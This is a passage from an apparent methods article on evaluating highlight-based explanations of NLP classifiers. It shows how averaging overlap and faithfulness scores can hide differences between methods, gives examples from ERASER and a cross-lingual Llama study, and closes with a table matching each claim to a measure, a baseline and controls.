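Combining overlap and faithfulness into a single score can hide differences between methods. On ERASER's movie reviews, attention ranks first, the gradient second and LIME third by AUPRC, which measures overlap. The order reverses for comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness, so each method has an average rank of 2. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the choice of method doesn't matter, although it matters a good deal for both overlap and faithfulness.

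Averaging the raw scores instead gives 0.273 for attention, 0.264 for the gradient and 0.234 for LIME. Attention wins because the AUPRC scores, which measure agreement with people, are more spread out than the comprehensiveness scores, which gives them an unintended extra influence on the average.

The cross-lingual study has a clearer example. When Llama 3.1 8B explained Arabic e-SNLI pairs in English instead of Arabic, its overlap score rose from 0.391 to 0.512 and its comprehensiveness fell from 0.781 to 0.662. The average of the two scores barely changed, from 0.586 to 0.587. A developer tracking only the average would miss that the cited words had become more like those people cite and that the labels depended on them less.

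A combined score makes sense when a reader needs both parts, such as a correct verdict and a source to check. Glockner and colleagues report that their fact-checker both gave the right verdict and chose a full set of marked evidence 72.2% of the time without training on the marks and 83.9% of the time with it. Both parts of the score concern the claim and the document, so neither is used as a proxy for a fact about the model.

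DeYoung and colleagues made a better choice for their benchmark by not favoring any one measure and by calling its public table a "results board" rather than a leaderboard.

### Matching the measure to the claim

A third kind of claim, that highlights help people, needs its own test. Asking people whether an explanation seems faithful is not enough. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* reports an experiment in which people's ratings of an explanation's faithfulness had almost no correlation with its faithfulness measured against reference tokens (below 0.03 in every case). Adding scores from SHAP, an attribution method, made people rate GPT's explanations as slightly more faithful but did not help them identify the faithful ones.

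Overlap is a better guide to what people find convincing. In *Lost in Interpretation*, bilingual raters judged how well each written explanation justified the label, and their ratings correlated with overlap at 0.67. But the raters saw the written explanations, not the cited words, and a convincing explanation can still lead a coder to accept a wrong code. To find out whether highlights help, researchers have to measure coders' decisions, including when the classifier is wrong.

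| Claim | Measure | Baseline | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method finds text that supports the conclusion | Overlap with human-marked spans, plus an expert check of highlights that miss them | Random highlights of the same length, and the agreement between two trained annotators | Mark all the evidence where possible; set the cut-off on separate documents; state which systems trained on marked spans |
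| The method reveals what the model relied on | An erasure test that fits the claim: comprehensiveness for "the model needed this", sufficiency for "this was enough"; and a planted-cue test on a copy of the same model | Random highlights of the same length, and the best score possible for that model | Compare methods on one model; include its wrong predictions; try several lengths and more than one way of removing text |
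| The highlights help a user | The speed and accuracy of people's decisions | The same task without highlights, and with random ones | Include cases where the model is wrong; count how often people accept its mistakes; record trust separately |
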